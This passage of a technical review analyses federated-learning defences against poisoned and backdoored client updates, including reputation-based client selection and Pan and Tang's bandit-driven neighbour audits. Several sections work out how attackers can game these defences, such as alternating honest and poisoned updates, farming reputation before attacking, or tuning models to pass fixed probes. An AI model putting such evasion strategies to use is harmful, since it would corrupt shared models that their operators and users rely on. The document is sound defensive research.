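The other three parts of the defence act on the selected clients' updates. A collusion detector rejects any update whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8. MAB-RFL's similarity check rejects only the largest group of similar updates, but this detector rejects them all, so a decoy group no longer protects the real attackers. An attacker who can see honest updates could still copy one, which would also get the honest client flagged and damage its record. An outlier detector then identifies updates that lie far from the average along the direction of greatest variation. Finally, an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce earlier accepted updates, reconstructs any current updates that still look slightly wrong.

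Wan and colleagues ran 50 clients for 100 rounds, normally with 15 malicious, and averaged the results of three runs. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack, the defence reached 73.43% accuracy, against 75.51% for plain averaging without an attack. The best of the five rivals, FLTrust, reached 56.20%. It compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data. With 48% of clients malicious, the new defence reached 71.61% and FLTrust 46.42%. The methods differed much less on the easier datasets, and on MNIST three rivals roughly matched the new defence under the same attack.

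Wan and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with one part removed at a time. The table shows which attacks each part helps against by giving the accuracy lost without it, in percentage points. In inner product manipulation, the attackers send a reversed version of an honest update, while in sign flipping, each attacker reverses its own update.

| Part removed | A Little Is Enough | Inner product manipulation | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
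|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client selection | 0.57 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 3.37 |
| Collusion detector | 4.85 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Outlier detector | 1.13 | 1.53 | 10.50 | 5.46 |
| Autoencoder | 2.01 | 1.39 | 2.37 | 2.01 |

Client selection helps a little against every attack, while each detector helps most against the attacks it was built to catch. None of these figures tests the remedy for delayed attacks, because no attacker in the experiments switches between honest and malicious behaviour. When a client attacks steadily, its last ten selections look much like its whole history, so the second record adds almost nothing. The ablation therefore measures the benefit of selecting clients by their record, but measuring the benefit of the ten-selection window would require running a delayed attack against both Wan and colleagues' rule and the lifetime rule.

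### Alternating to stay within the window

An attacker who knows the rule can keep mixing good and bad updates instead of switching once from good to bad. Suppose the client repeats a pattern of seven honest updates and three poisoned ones, and the detectors judge all of them correctly. Any ten consecutive selections then contain exactly seven benign updates, so the server draws from Beta(8, 4) and selects the client in two rounds out of three, on average, for as long as training lasts. A lifetime record would settle at the same 70% share, so the window, which detects changes in behaviour, adds no protection against a steady mixture.

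Alternating between honest and poisoned updates can do even more harm than always attacking. If 10% of poisoned updates pass the detectors, a client that always attacks gets one merged in about 1.3% of rounds, as above. A client that attacks in six of every ten selections keeps its chance of selection near 45%, so it gets one merged in about 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 2.7% of rounds. Its honest updates raise its chance of selection by more than enough to make up for the missed attacks.

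One defence is to make trust slower to gain than to lose. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.05 to a client's reputation after benign behaviour and subtracts 0.15 after suspicious behaviour. If nothing else changes reputation and the server catches every malicious update, the gains and losses cancel out when one update in four is malicious. An attacker that misbehaves more often than that loses reputation on average, but one that misbehaves 20% of the time gains 0.01 per update.

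Younesi and colleagues tested only the 30% case, which is just on the losing side of that line. They simulated 100 clients and selected ten per round for 200 rounds. With 20% of clients alternating, the full system reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and removing the reputation decay lowered this to 80.2%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.7%. Some of that loss is not due to alternation, since removing the decay also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.0 to 6.6 points under three simpler attacks without alternation. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, removing it lowered accuracy slightly less under alternation (4.6 points) than when attackers scaled up their updates (5.0). The decay seems useful in general, and only the MNIST results suggest that it is especially useful against clients that alternate.

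### Waiting before the attack

In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) varied when an attack starts. They ran 20 clients for 100 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, with six clients planting a backdoor from round 0, 30 or 60. They tested three defences: Multi-Krum, which keeps the 13 updates closest to their neighbours; a version that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours; and a version that also weights this averaging by reputation. The attack success rate stayed between 9.6% and 9.8% in all nine combinations of defence and starting round, about chance level with ten classes. Bouchiha and Blanc credit reputation with the lowest rates, but its lead is never more than 0.1 percentage points, and when the attack starts at round 60 it does no better than neighbour averaging alone.

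Delaying the attack did seem to raise the share of honest clients wrongly rejected, from 7% to 18% and then 26% for Multi-Krum. Bouchiha and Blanc explain this by attackers blending in with honest clients before they act. Multi-Krum's numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that it rejects seven of the 20 updates in every round whatever they contain. During the attack, six of the seven are malicious, so it wrongly rejects one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. Before the attack, all 20 clients behave honestly, so it wrongly rejects seven of 20, or 35%. Averaged over 100 rounds, these rates would give about 16% and 24% for the two later starts.

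In these runs the detectors caught at least 98% of malicious updates, however long the attackers had waited, so a trust record could add little. Waiting helps an attacker more if detection gets worse over time. *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does, because all updates shrink as the model converges and poisoned ones become harder to tell apart. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, two of the ten clients relabelled dogs as cats. Over rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against Multi-Krum, compared with 47% with no defence. An attacker that behaved well until then would have built up trust by the time it faced the weakened detectors. The paper calls this strategy adaptive strategic dormancy but gives no separate results for it.

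Trusting the wrong clients early can make an attack more likely to succeed. A version of the system that scored clients only by estimated contribution gave the malicious clients high scores in the first rounds. The attack then succeeded 67% of the time, more often than with no defence. Filtering updates by their statistics before scoring reduced the rate to 19%.

A delayed attack also becomes more dangerous when trust determines how much an update counts, not just who takes part. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a client's reputation multiplies the weight of its update, and old evidence is discounted by 5% per round. After 30 good rounds and 10 bad ones, a client would still have a reputation of 0.54, so its updates would carry more than half the weight they would have under full trust. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such "reputation farming" would delay detection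 and that discounting is only a partial defence.

A server can also keep no record of workers' past behaviour. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) analyses workers that switch between honest and malicious behaviour. Its method bases each step on gradients computed in that round, so switching between rounds does not invalidate the analysis, and past good behaviour gives an attacker no advantage. Switching within a round is harder to handle, because a single bad gradient can spoil a worker's average. Such a server also has the same short memory as the standard aggregation rules.

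## Auditing neighbours with a discounted upper confidence bound

Pan and Tang's defence for decentralised networks keeps a record of each neighbour and gives older evidence less weight. It is the most direct use of an upper confidence bound for choosing neighbours under attack. A few honest clients, called defence nodes, test the models that their neighbours send. The tests need no training, only forward passes, in which a model processes an input and produces an answer, but Pan and Tang assume that testing every neighbour in every round would take too much computation. Each defence node therefore has an audit budget and uses the bandit to choose which neighbours to test.

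Pan and Tang reject both choosing neighbours at random and always choosing the most trusted ones. Always choosing the most trusted carries the usual risk of settling too early. On non-IID data, the node would also miss what it could have learned from the data of any honest client it excluded.

### One round at a defence node

Each round runs as follows.

1. For each neighbour, the node computes an index, which is the neighbour's trust score plus an exploration bonus.
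2. It draws the neighbours to audit at random, with chances proportional to the index.
3. It runs three tests on each drawn neighbour's model and converts the results into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. It moves each audited neighbour's trust score towards the reward.
5. It drops every audited neighbour whose new trust score is 0.4 or lower.
6. It draws again from those that remain, with chances proportional to trust.
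7. It replaces its own model with the plain average of the models it drew.

In the experiments, a defence node audits 90% of its neighbours and merges 80% of those that pass, rounding both numbers up. With ten neighbours it audits nine, and if six of them pass, it merges five. Because of the rounding, a node with nine or fewer neighbours audits all of them, so the bandit does not affect the selection. The simulated networks have 20 clients, so a node has at most 19 neighbours and leaves at most one unaudited per round.

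At that rate, the draw in step 2 can't be truly proportional to the index either. When a node audits nine out of ten neighbours, their chances of being audited average 0.9. No chance can exceed 1, so the neighbour with the highest index is at most 11% more likely to be audited than the average neighbour.

The average in step 7 leaves out the node's own model. In the equations behind Pan and Tang's convergence theorem, each client trains before it mixes, so a defence node's training affects its mixed model only through neighbours that have merged the node's trained model into their own.

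### Exploring without merging

In a standard bandit, trying an arm means accepting its outcome, good or bad, so the UCB1 server in the earlier example merged malicious client E's update when it tried E. Under Pan and Tang's rule, a large bonus only leads the node to audit a neighbour. The node would test E's model, lower E's trust score, and keep the model out of the average while the score stayed at 0.4 or below. Exploration then takes some computation but doesn't let E poison the node's model.

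The separation is incomplete because step 5 uses the trust score rather than the current audit result. Suppose a neighbour has a trust score of 0.6, each new reward counts for 10% of the score, and the neighbour turns malicious and earns 0 from then on. Its trust falls to 0.54, 0.49, 0.44 and then 0.39, so its first three poisoned models stay eligible for the average even though each failed its audit. Also requiring a minimum reward in the current round would exclude these models.

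*Your Neighbors Know* (2026) presents ARGUS, a defence with such a veto. Every client tests each neighbour it has not ejected, and when a test flags a model, the client asks others to confirm the finding before rejecting the model. The client merges a model only if it has not rejected that model in that round and the neighbour's status is "trusted". ARGUS sets no limit on the number of audits, so it has nothing to explore and uses no bandit. It never tests an ejected client again, whereas Pan and Tang's index eventually selects every neighbour for another audit.

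### The three tests

The first test, called stochastic entropy anomaly, feeds the model nonsense. For an image model, the node uses a checkerboard of extreme pixel values, random noise, and a shift of whole colour channels. For a text model, it uses random words, one word repeated, and two words alternating. An honest model has no reason to prefer any class for such an input and should spread its probability fairly evenly. A backdoor needs weights large enough to override the normal answer, so an input that happens to resemble the trigger even slightly may push the probability onto the attacker's class. The test score is the largest value, over all the probes, of

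top probability × (1 − entropy / ln K)

where K is the number of classes and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, up to a maximum of ln K. With five classes, an even spread scores 0. A model that gives one class 90% and divides the rest equally scores 0.64.

Pan and Tang rely on attackers not knowing the exact probes. But two of the three image probes are fixed patterns, so an attacker who has read the paper could train its model to be unsure about them. Pan and Tang do expect attackers to train their models to be unsure about noise in general, and they designed the second test to catch this.

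A model that gives low-confidence outputs on noise but high-confidence outputs on triggered inputs must have a sharp boundary between the two. The second test therefore adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of an ordinary input and measures how far the output probabilities move. The node does this 8 times for text and 16 times for images. It measures the movement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The test score is exp(−κ × average divergence), with κ = 5 for text, so a model whose output does not move scores 1 and a model with an average divergence of 0.2 scores 0.37.

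The third test computes the kurtosis of neuron activity in one layer while the model processes 16 clean examples. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The idea is that a fainter trigger needs stronger weights to change the answer. Pan and Tang show that if the trigger shifts the layer's input by at most ε, some neuron must have weights of order 1/ε, so the fourth power of its activity must be of order 1/ε⁴.

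The argument is weaker than these powers suggest. The bound falls with the fourth power of the number of neurons that carry the backdoor, so an attacker who spreads the backdoor over ten neurons instead of one lowers the bound by a factor of 10,000. The bound also applies to raw activity, whereas kurtosis divides by the fourth power of the standard deviation and so can never exceed the number of neurons in the layer, however strongly one of them responds.

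### From test results to trust

None of the three tests has a natural pass mark, so the node compares its neighbours with one another. For each test it computes

Z = |score − median| / MAD

where the median runs over the neighbours audited in that round, and MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median distance from it. Pan and Tang avoid the more familiar standard deviation because a few extreme attackers can inflate it and so hide themselves. The reward r and the new trust score Q are then

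r = exp(−(Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃))

Q_new = (1 − α) Q_old + α r

with one Z for each test. Every neighbour starts at Q = 0.5, and the smoothing factor α sets how much the latest audit counts. A neighbour that the node does not audit keeps its old score.

This reward is strict. A neighbour whose distance from the median is exactly typical has Z = 1 on all three tests, so its reward is e⁻³, or about 0.05. Pan and Tang's list of settings omits α, so the table uses α = 0.1 as an example. It compares this typical neighbour with an attacker whose reward is always about 0 and a neighbour that always lies within a tenth of a MAD of the median.

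| Audits so far | Attacker, reward 0 | Typical neighbour, reward 0.05 | Very central neighbour, reward 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The typical neighbour and the attacker both fall below 0.4 at the third audit. Changing α hardly helps, because a larger value removes both sooner, and a value below about 0.015 would keep even the attacker above the threshold for all 15 rounds of the experiments.

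To keep its place in the long run, a neighbour needs an average reward above 0.4. Exceeding 0.4 in a single round requires the three deviations to add up to less than 0.92. By the definition of the MAD, at least half of the audited neighbours have Z ≥ 1 on any given test, so at most half can reach 0.4 in any round, even if everyone is honest. Usually, far fewer would reach it. If honest scores were normally distributed and the three tests were independent, the average reward would be about 0.07. If a node audits only two neighbours, each lies equally far from the midpoint between them, so both get 0.05 whatever they send, unless their scores are identical.

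Pan and Tang also tried a threshold of 0.5. A neighbour then needs a reward above 0.5 at its first audit to pass, whatever the value of α, so by the formula each defence node would drop at least half of the neighbours it audits in the first round. Yet accuracy changed little. A network may learn well enough from half of its links, or their released code may compute the reward differently from the published formula. Pan and Tang also do not specify what a node does when no neighbour passes and it has no models to average.

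The median-based score comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993), but they use it much more leniently. They multiply Z by 0.6745, which puts it on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data, and they label an observation as a possible outlier only when the result exceeds 3.5, which corresponds to Z = 5.2. Pan and Tang's formula would give a reward of 0.006 to a neighbour at that limit on one test and at the median on the other two. Iglewicz and Hoaglin also intend the label as a reason to investigate, and they want any rule for discarding data to be conservative.

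Restoring the factor 0.6745 would raise the typical neighbour's reward to 0.13 and delay its exclusion by one audit. Averaging the three deviations instead of adding them would give a reward of 0.37. That is still too low, although with α = 0.1 the trust score would take 14 audits to fall below 0.4. Counting only the part of each deviation that exceeds 5.2 would work better, because a typical neighbour would then earn a reward of 1 and an extreme one would still earn almost nothing.

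The formula also penalises deviations in either direction equally, so a model that gives unusually even probabilities on nonsense inputs loses as much trust as one that is suspiciously confident.

Like MAB-RFL's second detector, this comparison needs an honest majority, here among the audited neighbours. Pan and Tang kept malicious clients below half of every defence node's neighbours in their experiments, but with a smaller audit budget a node could still select mostly malicious neighbours to audit, especially in the first rounds.

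### The discounted index

The index that decides who gets an audit is

U_t(j) = Q_t(j) + c √(2 ln n_γ(t) / N_γ(t, j))

Here Q_t(j) is neighbour j's trust score in round t, and c is the exploration constant, 0.5 in the experiments. N_γ(t, j) counts the node's audits of j, giving older audits less weight. An audit from k rounds ago adds γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of these counts over all neighbours is n_γ(t). With γ = 1, all audits count equally, and the bonus is UCB1's bonus multiplied by c, except that the total number of audits replaces the round number. Because of the 2 under the root, Pan and Tang's 0.5 corresponds to about 0.71 in the form c√(ln t / N), where UCB1 has √2. A larger c spreads the audits more evenly across neighbours.

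Pan and Tang list no value for γ either. If γ = 0.9 and a node audits nine of its ten neighbours per round, the total n_γ settles at 90. A neighbour that the node audits every round has a discounted count of 10 and a bonus of 0.47. If the node then skips it for 10 rounds in a row, the count falls to 3.5 and the bonus rises to 0.80. After 30 skipped rounds, the bonus is 2.3, which exceeds any possible trust score.

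Pan and Tang attribute the growth of a neglected neighbour's bonus to the logarithm, which they say increases steadily. The logarithm does so only when γ = 1. With any discounting, n_γ and its logarithm level off, and the bonus grows because the neighbour's own count decays. Their conclusion that no neighbour permanently loses its chance of an audit still holds, and the bonus recovers much faster than under UCB1. The formula needs a special rule for a neighbour that the node has never audited, because a count of zero leaves the bonus undefined. UCB1 avoids this problem by trying every option once at the start, but Pan and Tang's algorithm has no such opening round.

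The discounted UCB is an older method for bandits whose arms change. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed it in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed it for rewards whose means jump at unknown times. They showed why a rule like UCB1 copes badly with such jumps. Any policy whose regret grows only logarithmically when the arms are stable must have regret of order at least T/ln T over T rounds when they change. For discounted UCB, they bounded the expected number of times the player chooses an arm while it is not the best:

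B · T(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) + C · (Υ/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(1 − γ))

where Υ is the number of jumps, and B and C depend on γ, with B also growing as the gap between the arms narrows. The first term is the price of forgetting, since the player has to keep retesting arms it once knew to be worse. The second is the price of remembering, since old rewards mislead the player for a while after each jump. Moving γ towards 1 lowers the first and raises the second.

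Pan and Tang keep the discounted count but change the rest of the method, so Garivier and Moulines's bound on plays of an inferior arm no longer applies. They prove no bound of their own for the selection. Discounted UCB always plays the arm with the highest index, whereas Pan and Tang's node draws neighbours at random in proportion to the index. When the budget is small, a neighbour whose index stays at half the average therefore keeps receiving about half the average number of audits. The rewards also depend on which other neighbours the node audits in the same round, while Garivier and Moulines assume independent rewards. Even if their bound applied, it would be of little practical use here. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.5 and 15 rounds, the bound is more than 400 plays of an inferior arm.

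Another change, in how the trust score weights new observations, makes the defence slower to react. In discounted UCB, the reward average uses the same fading weights as the count, so a new observation gets most of the weight after a long gap. With γ = 0.9, it gets 89% if the only earlier audit was 20 rounds ago. In Pan and Tang's trust score, it always gets α, which is 10% in the example above. The bonus leads to a new audit of a long-unaudited neighbour because the old evidence is stale, but the trust update still gives that evidence 90% of the weight.

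### Placing the defence nodes

Only four of the 20 clients in the experiments are defence nodes, which run audits. Pan and Tang want every client to be covered, meaning that it is a defence node or has one as a neighbour. Finding the smallest set of defence nodes that covers a whole network is computationally hard, so they use approximations suited to two kinds of network.

In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many links and most clients have few. The method scores each candidate defence node by combining its number of links with its betweenness, the share of shortest paths in its local surroundings that run through it. It then goes through the highest-scoring candidates and selects those that cover at least one client not already covered. This places defence nodes at the hubs and bottlenecks that carry much of the traffic between other clients.

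In a random-regular network, every client has the same number of links, so there are no hubs. Each client broadcasts how many uncovered clients it would cover, and becomes a defence node if its number is higher than every neighbour's. At the start all the numbers are equal, so the published rule cannot select anyone without a way to break ties. Four nodes can cover 20 clients in such a network only if each client has at least four neighbours.

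In every round, ordinary clients give 50% of the weight to their own model, 45% to their defence neighbours and 5% to all other neighbours, without testing anything themselves. In the first example, client A had a value of 1.8 and two neighbours, B at 2.0 and the malicious E at −33.4. With equal weights, A's mixture was about −9.9. If B is a defence node, the mixture becomes 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 2.0 − 0.05 × 33.4 = 0.13. The damage is much smaller, but the result is still far from 2, and E could undo the protection by sending a value several times larger in magnitude.

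This arrangement requires the defence nodes to be honest. The placement rule is based only on a client's position in the network, so a malicious client at a hub could become a defence node. Its ordinary neighbours would then give it up to 45% of the weight without testing it. In a random-regular network, a malicious client might not need a good position, because the rule does not check the number that a client broadcasts.

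### What the convergence theorem covers

Pan and Tang prove a bound on how well the whole network trains under attack. It concerns the average, over T rounds, of the squared gradient of the ordinary training loss at the clients' average model. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the model would no longer reduce the loss. The bound is

O(1/√(nT)) + O(1/(T(1 − ρ_nom)²)) + O(q C²/(1 − ρ_err)²)

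where n is the number of clients, q the malicious share, and C the largest change that a malicious client can inject in one round. ρ_nom describes how slowly honest models come to agree, and ρ_err how much of an injected error survives from one round to the next. Both have to be below 1.

The first two terms vanish as training continues, but the third leaves a floor that depends on the attackers' share and strength and on how well the network damps errors. If ρ_err rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the floor quadruples. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, that gradients are bounded in size and variance, that the learning rate shrinks like 1/√T, and that the network stays connected enough for information to spread.

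Pan and Tang infer a trade-off from the bound. Rejecting malicious neighbours lowers ρ_err, but rejecting honest ones removes useful links and pushes ρ_nom towards 1, which slows training. Under the strict reward formula, the defence nodes would reject honest neighbours, and losing those links would be most harmful there because the defence nodes are the network's hubs.

The theorem gives no guidance on how to run the bandit, because the exploration constant, discount factor, smoothing factor and audit budget do not appear in the bound. The selection matters only through the weights that defence nodes give to their neighbours, so any other selection method that produced equally good weights would have the same guarantee. The theorem also does not limit the attack success rate, since a backdoored model can have a very small gradient on the ordinary loss.

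The theorem's condition that ρ_err be below 1 also conflicts with the attacker that Pan and Tang describe. To keep its backdoor from fading, a malicious client gives its own model a weight of 1 − ε and its neighbours only ε, which can be arbitrarily small. By definition, ρ_err is then at least (1 − ε)(1 + ηL), where η is the learning rate and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. If ηL is 0.01, ρ_err can be below 1 only when ε is more than about 1%, so the theorem does not cover a network with an attacker that gives its neighbours less weight than that.

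## What the exploration constant does: a worked example

Pan and Tang's convergence theorem does not involve the exploration constant c, so we have to work out c's effect from the index. A small example with round numbers is enough for this.

Take a defence node with six neighbours. Five are honest and have a trust score of 0.8, and the sixth is malicious and has a trust score of 0.1. The node has audited each of them 10 times, or 60 times in all, and does not discount old audits. (Pan and Tang's reward formula is too strict for five neighbours out of six to reach 0.8, so the example assumes a gentler one.)

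### Drawing in proportion to the index

With equal counts, all six neighbours have the same bonus:

c √(2 ln 60 / 10) = 0.905c

At c = 0.5 the bonus is 0.45, which gives each honest neighbour an index of 1.25 and the malicious one 0.55. If the node draws one neighbour with probability proportional to the index, it has an 8.1% chance of drawing the malicious one, from 0.55 / (5 × 1.25 + 0.55).

| c | Bonus | Honest index | Malicious index | Malicious share of one draw |
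|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 12.8% |

As c grows, the share rises gradually toward 16.7%, its value under uniform choice. Increasing c 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, only triples the share.

The first row shows that the random draw explores even without a bonus. A neighbour with a trust score of 0.1 still gets one draw in 41. The bonus matters more for a neighbour whose trust score is close to zero. At a trust score of 0.01, its share of the draws would be 0.25% with no bonus and 6.9% with c = 0.5.

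The effect of c also depends on the audit budget. If the node draws three different neighbours per round, one after another, it audits the malicious one in 15%, 28% and 41% of rounds for c = 0.1, 0.5 and 2 respectively, compared with 50% under uniform choice. With five draws, the figures are 37%, 59% and 75%, compared with 83%. With six draws, as in Pan and Tang's settings, c has no effect.

### Taking the highest index

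UCB1 always plays the option with the highest index, which makes it much more sensitive to c. In the example, the malicious neighbour's index is 0.7 below the others for every value of c, so it cannot be the next choice. The node returns to it only after further audits have reduced the honest neighbours' bonuses and the logarithm has raised its own. If N is the number of times the node has audited the malicious neighbour, n the number for each honest one and t the total, the node returns when

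0.1 + c √(2 ln t / N) > 0.8 + c √(2 ln t / n)

Once n is large, the last term is negligible, and solving for t gives

t > e^(0.49N / 2c²)

where 0.49 is the square of the 0.7 gap. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the number of bad audits and with 1/c².

Suppose the node has audited a malicious neighbour once and scored it 0.1. With c = 0.1, the exponent is 24.5, so the node audits that neighbour again after about 44 billion audits. With c = 0.5, the exponent is only 0.98. The wait is then so short that the honest neighbours' bonuses still matter, and the full inequality is needed. It first holds after 26 audits, when each honest neighbour has had five. The malicious neighbour's index is then 1.376 and each honest neighbour's is 1.371, so the malicious neighbour gets the 27th audit.

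| c | Its next audit, if each neighbour has had one | Its next audit, if each has had 10 | Its audits among the first 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | number 44 billion | about number 10¹⁰⁶ | 1 |
| 0.5 | number 27 | about number 38,000 | 2 |
| 2 | number 12 | number 132 | 8 |

The last column assumes that scores never vary and that the node starts by auditing each neighbour once. The 90 audits correspond to auditing all six neighbours in each of 15 rounds, the length of Pan and Tang's runs. Uniform choice would give the malicious neighbour 15 of them.

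*Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) derives the same relation as a limit on the number of plays. With two options, constant rewards and a bonus of √(ρ ln t / N), the rule plays the worse option at most ρ ln t / Δ² + 1 times, where Δ is the gap between the two rewards. Pan and Tang's bonus has this form with ρ = 2c².

Under the highest-index rule, a small c can exclude a neighbour for the rest of training after one bad score. Proportional sampling with the same c still selects that neighbour in about one draw in 24, but it also means the node keeps auditing neighbours with long records of bad scores.

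### An honest neighbour with the same score

These calculations don't depend on why the sixth neighbour scored 0.1. If it is an honest client with unusual data, excluding it is a mistake that the node should correct.

Suppose the shared model has since adapted to this client's data, and each new audit would give the client a reward of 0.8. If each reward counts for 10% of the trust score, the client's trust after k more audits is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.9ᵏ, which passes the threshold of 0.4 at the sixth audit. With three audits per round, six audits take about 40 rounds at c = 0.1, 22 at c = 0.5 and 15 at c = 2. The real waits would be somewhat shorter because audits become more frequent as trust rises, but at c = 0.5 the client would probably still miss most or all of a 15-round run.

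A malicious neighbour that starts behaving well to regain trust also needs six audits. Raising c brings the honest client back sooner, but it brings the attacker back sooner too.

An auditing node can use a larger c than a server that merges every update it selects, because revisiting an attacker wastes little more than computation.

Fan and Glynn (2021) give a theoretical reason to worry about the misjudged honest client in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*. They proved that when an algorithm is tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, the chance of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so very bad runs are not especially rare. The most likely cause is that the best option does badly in its first few plays and the algorithm then seldom tries it again. Doubling the exploration makes the chance fall like 1/x² instead. The number of exploratory plays is proportional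 to c², so this requires raising c by about 41%. Disastrous runs then become rarer, but every run wastes more plays on bad options.

### What discounting changes

Discounting brings a neglected neighbour back much sooner than the slow growth of the logarithm does.

If γ = 0.9 and the node audits all six neighbours in every round, each effective count settles at 10 and the total at 60, so the indexes are the same as before. If the node then audits only the five neighbours with the highest indexes, the honest neighbours' counts stay at 10, while the malicious one's count shrinks by 10% per round until its bonus makes up for the gap of 0.7.

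| c | Rounds skipped, γ = 0.9 | Rounds skipped, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | more than 10¹⁰⁵ |
| 0.5 | 18 | about 7,600 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 |

Over the 18 skipped rounds at c = 0.5, the total effective count falls from 60 to about 51, so the logarithm shrinks slightly. Pan and Tang attribute revisits to the logarithm, but here the revisit comes entirely from the decay of the neglected neighbour's own count.

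Discounting also makes the choice of c less critical, because the wait no longer grows exponentially with 1/c². When c is small, halving it lengthens the wait by only about 13 rounds. Under proportional sampling, the malicious neighbour's chance of being drawn rises to one in six after the same waits.

The drawback of discounting is that exploration never dies down. With γ = 0.9, no effective count can exceed 10, so at c = 0.5 the bonus stays at 0.45 or more while the total count is 60. If neighbours are drawn in proportion to their index, the malicious one keeps at least 8% of the draws. Without discounting, its share would fall to 3.7% after 1,000 audits of each neighbour.

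In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, UCB1 chose among three options over 10,000 plays. The third option's chance of giving a reward rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at play 3,000 and fell back at play 5,000. UCB1 detected the rise quickly, because it had rarely played that option and the option's bonus was large. After the fall, it took a very long time to switch back. By the same logic, c affects how soon a node detects that a distrusted neighbour has improved, but has little effect on how soon it detects that a trusted one has turned malicious. The node already audits the trusted neighbour often, and the delay comes from the weight of that neighbour's old rewards.

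For long runs, Garivier and Moulines suggest setting γ = 1 − √(Υ/T) / (4B), where Υ is the expected number of changes in T rounds and B is the largest possible reward. With B = 1, γ is 0.935 for one expected change in 15 rounds and 0.982 for one in 200.

### Why the textbook constant does not carry over

In Pan and Tang's form of the bonus, UCB1 has c = 1. This value is meant for rewards between 0 and 1, and is large enough for the noisiest rewards possible in that range. Larger rewards need a larger bonus, so Garivier and Moulines multiply it by B, the upper bound on rewards. If a server scored clients from 0 to 100 and kept c = 0.5, a bonus of 0.45 would be negligible compared with a gap of 70 points.

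The opposite problem arises when rewards are close together. Under Pan and Tang's published formula, with each reward again counting for 10%, a typical neighbour has a trust score of about 0.21 after 10 audits, and an attacker that always earns 0 has 0.17. With five typical neighbours, one attacker and c = 0.5, the attacker has a 15.8% chance of being chosen in a draw. This is close to the 16.7% it would have under uniform choice, so at this scale the bandit barely distinguishes the attacker from a typical neighbour.

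Less noisy scores need a smaller bonus. If a client's scores are normally distributed around its true mean with standard deviation σ, a bonus with c = 2σ gives the same protection against error as UCB1's, so σ = 0.1 would justify c = 0.2. Auer and colleagues tested a version of UCB1 that estimates each option's variance from its rewards. This version's bonus never exceeds the equivalent of c = 0.35, yet it did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, which ran for 100,000 plays. They could not prove a regret bound for it.

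Tuning c to the noise is risky if the noise estimate is wrong. With a true mean of 0.8 and σ = 0.1, a score of 0.1 would be seven standard deviations too low, and the chance of that is about one in 800 billion. If those figures are right, the algorithm should wait billions of audits before trying the client again. But an honest client could score 0.1 for a reason that the noise model leaves out, such as an unusual set of neighbours in the comparison. Fan and Glynn show that if the best option's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the length of the run. Rewards that are correlated over time have a similar effect, and a client's scores are probably correlated because its data change little between rounds.

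Theory gives a minimum for c, but only for long runs. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, report that for rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee of logarithmic expected regret fails below the critical value ρ = 1/2. Since ρ = 2c², Pan and Tang's c = 0.5 is exactly on this boundary. The requirement is stricter with discounting. Garivier and Moulines use a bonus twice as large, half of it to cover the error from outdated rewards, and their theorem needs the equivalent of c > 1.

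Neither minimum is much of a guide to 15 rounds of training, because in a short run the first few scores matter far more than the long-term growth rate of regret. Pan and Tang's node also does not take the highest index. *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) analyses a related UCB rule below its own threshold and concludes that the damage is mild if the shortfall is small and the run is moderately long.

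Knowing the run length in advance can also help. Salomon and Audibert describe a variant of UCB1 that replaces ln t with ln n, where n is the total number of plays. The probability of regret well above the usual logarithmic size then falls like 1/n, compared with 1/(ln n)³ for UCB1. For a node that plans 90 audits, the exploration bonus after the first six audits is 58% larger than under UCB1. This extra exploration comes early, so the node has a better chance of correcting a misjudgement of an honest neighbour while most of the training remains.

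### When the reward is wrong

This all assumes that the malicious neighbour scores badly. If its backdoored model passes the tests and earns a trust score of 0.9, against 0.8 for the honest neighbours, a smaller c means it is chosen more often. Under the highest-index rule with constant scores, it would receive about 65 of the first 90 audits at c = 0.1 and about 17 at c = 2. Under proportional sampling, when each neighbour has had 10 audits, its chance of being drawn is 17.8% at c = 0.5 and 17.2% at c = 2.

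Raising c brings these shares closer to one in six but never below it. When the reward favours the attacker, exploration can at best approach uniform choice, which ignores the reward. Exploration also cannot help an honest client whose data always give it a low score, because repeated audits will keep confirming that score.

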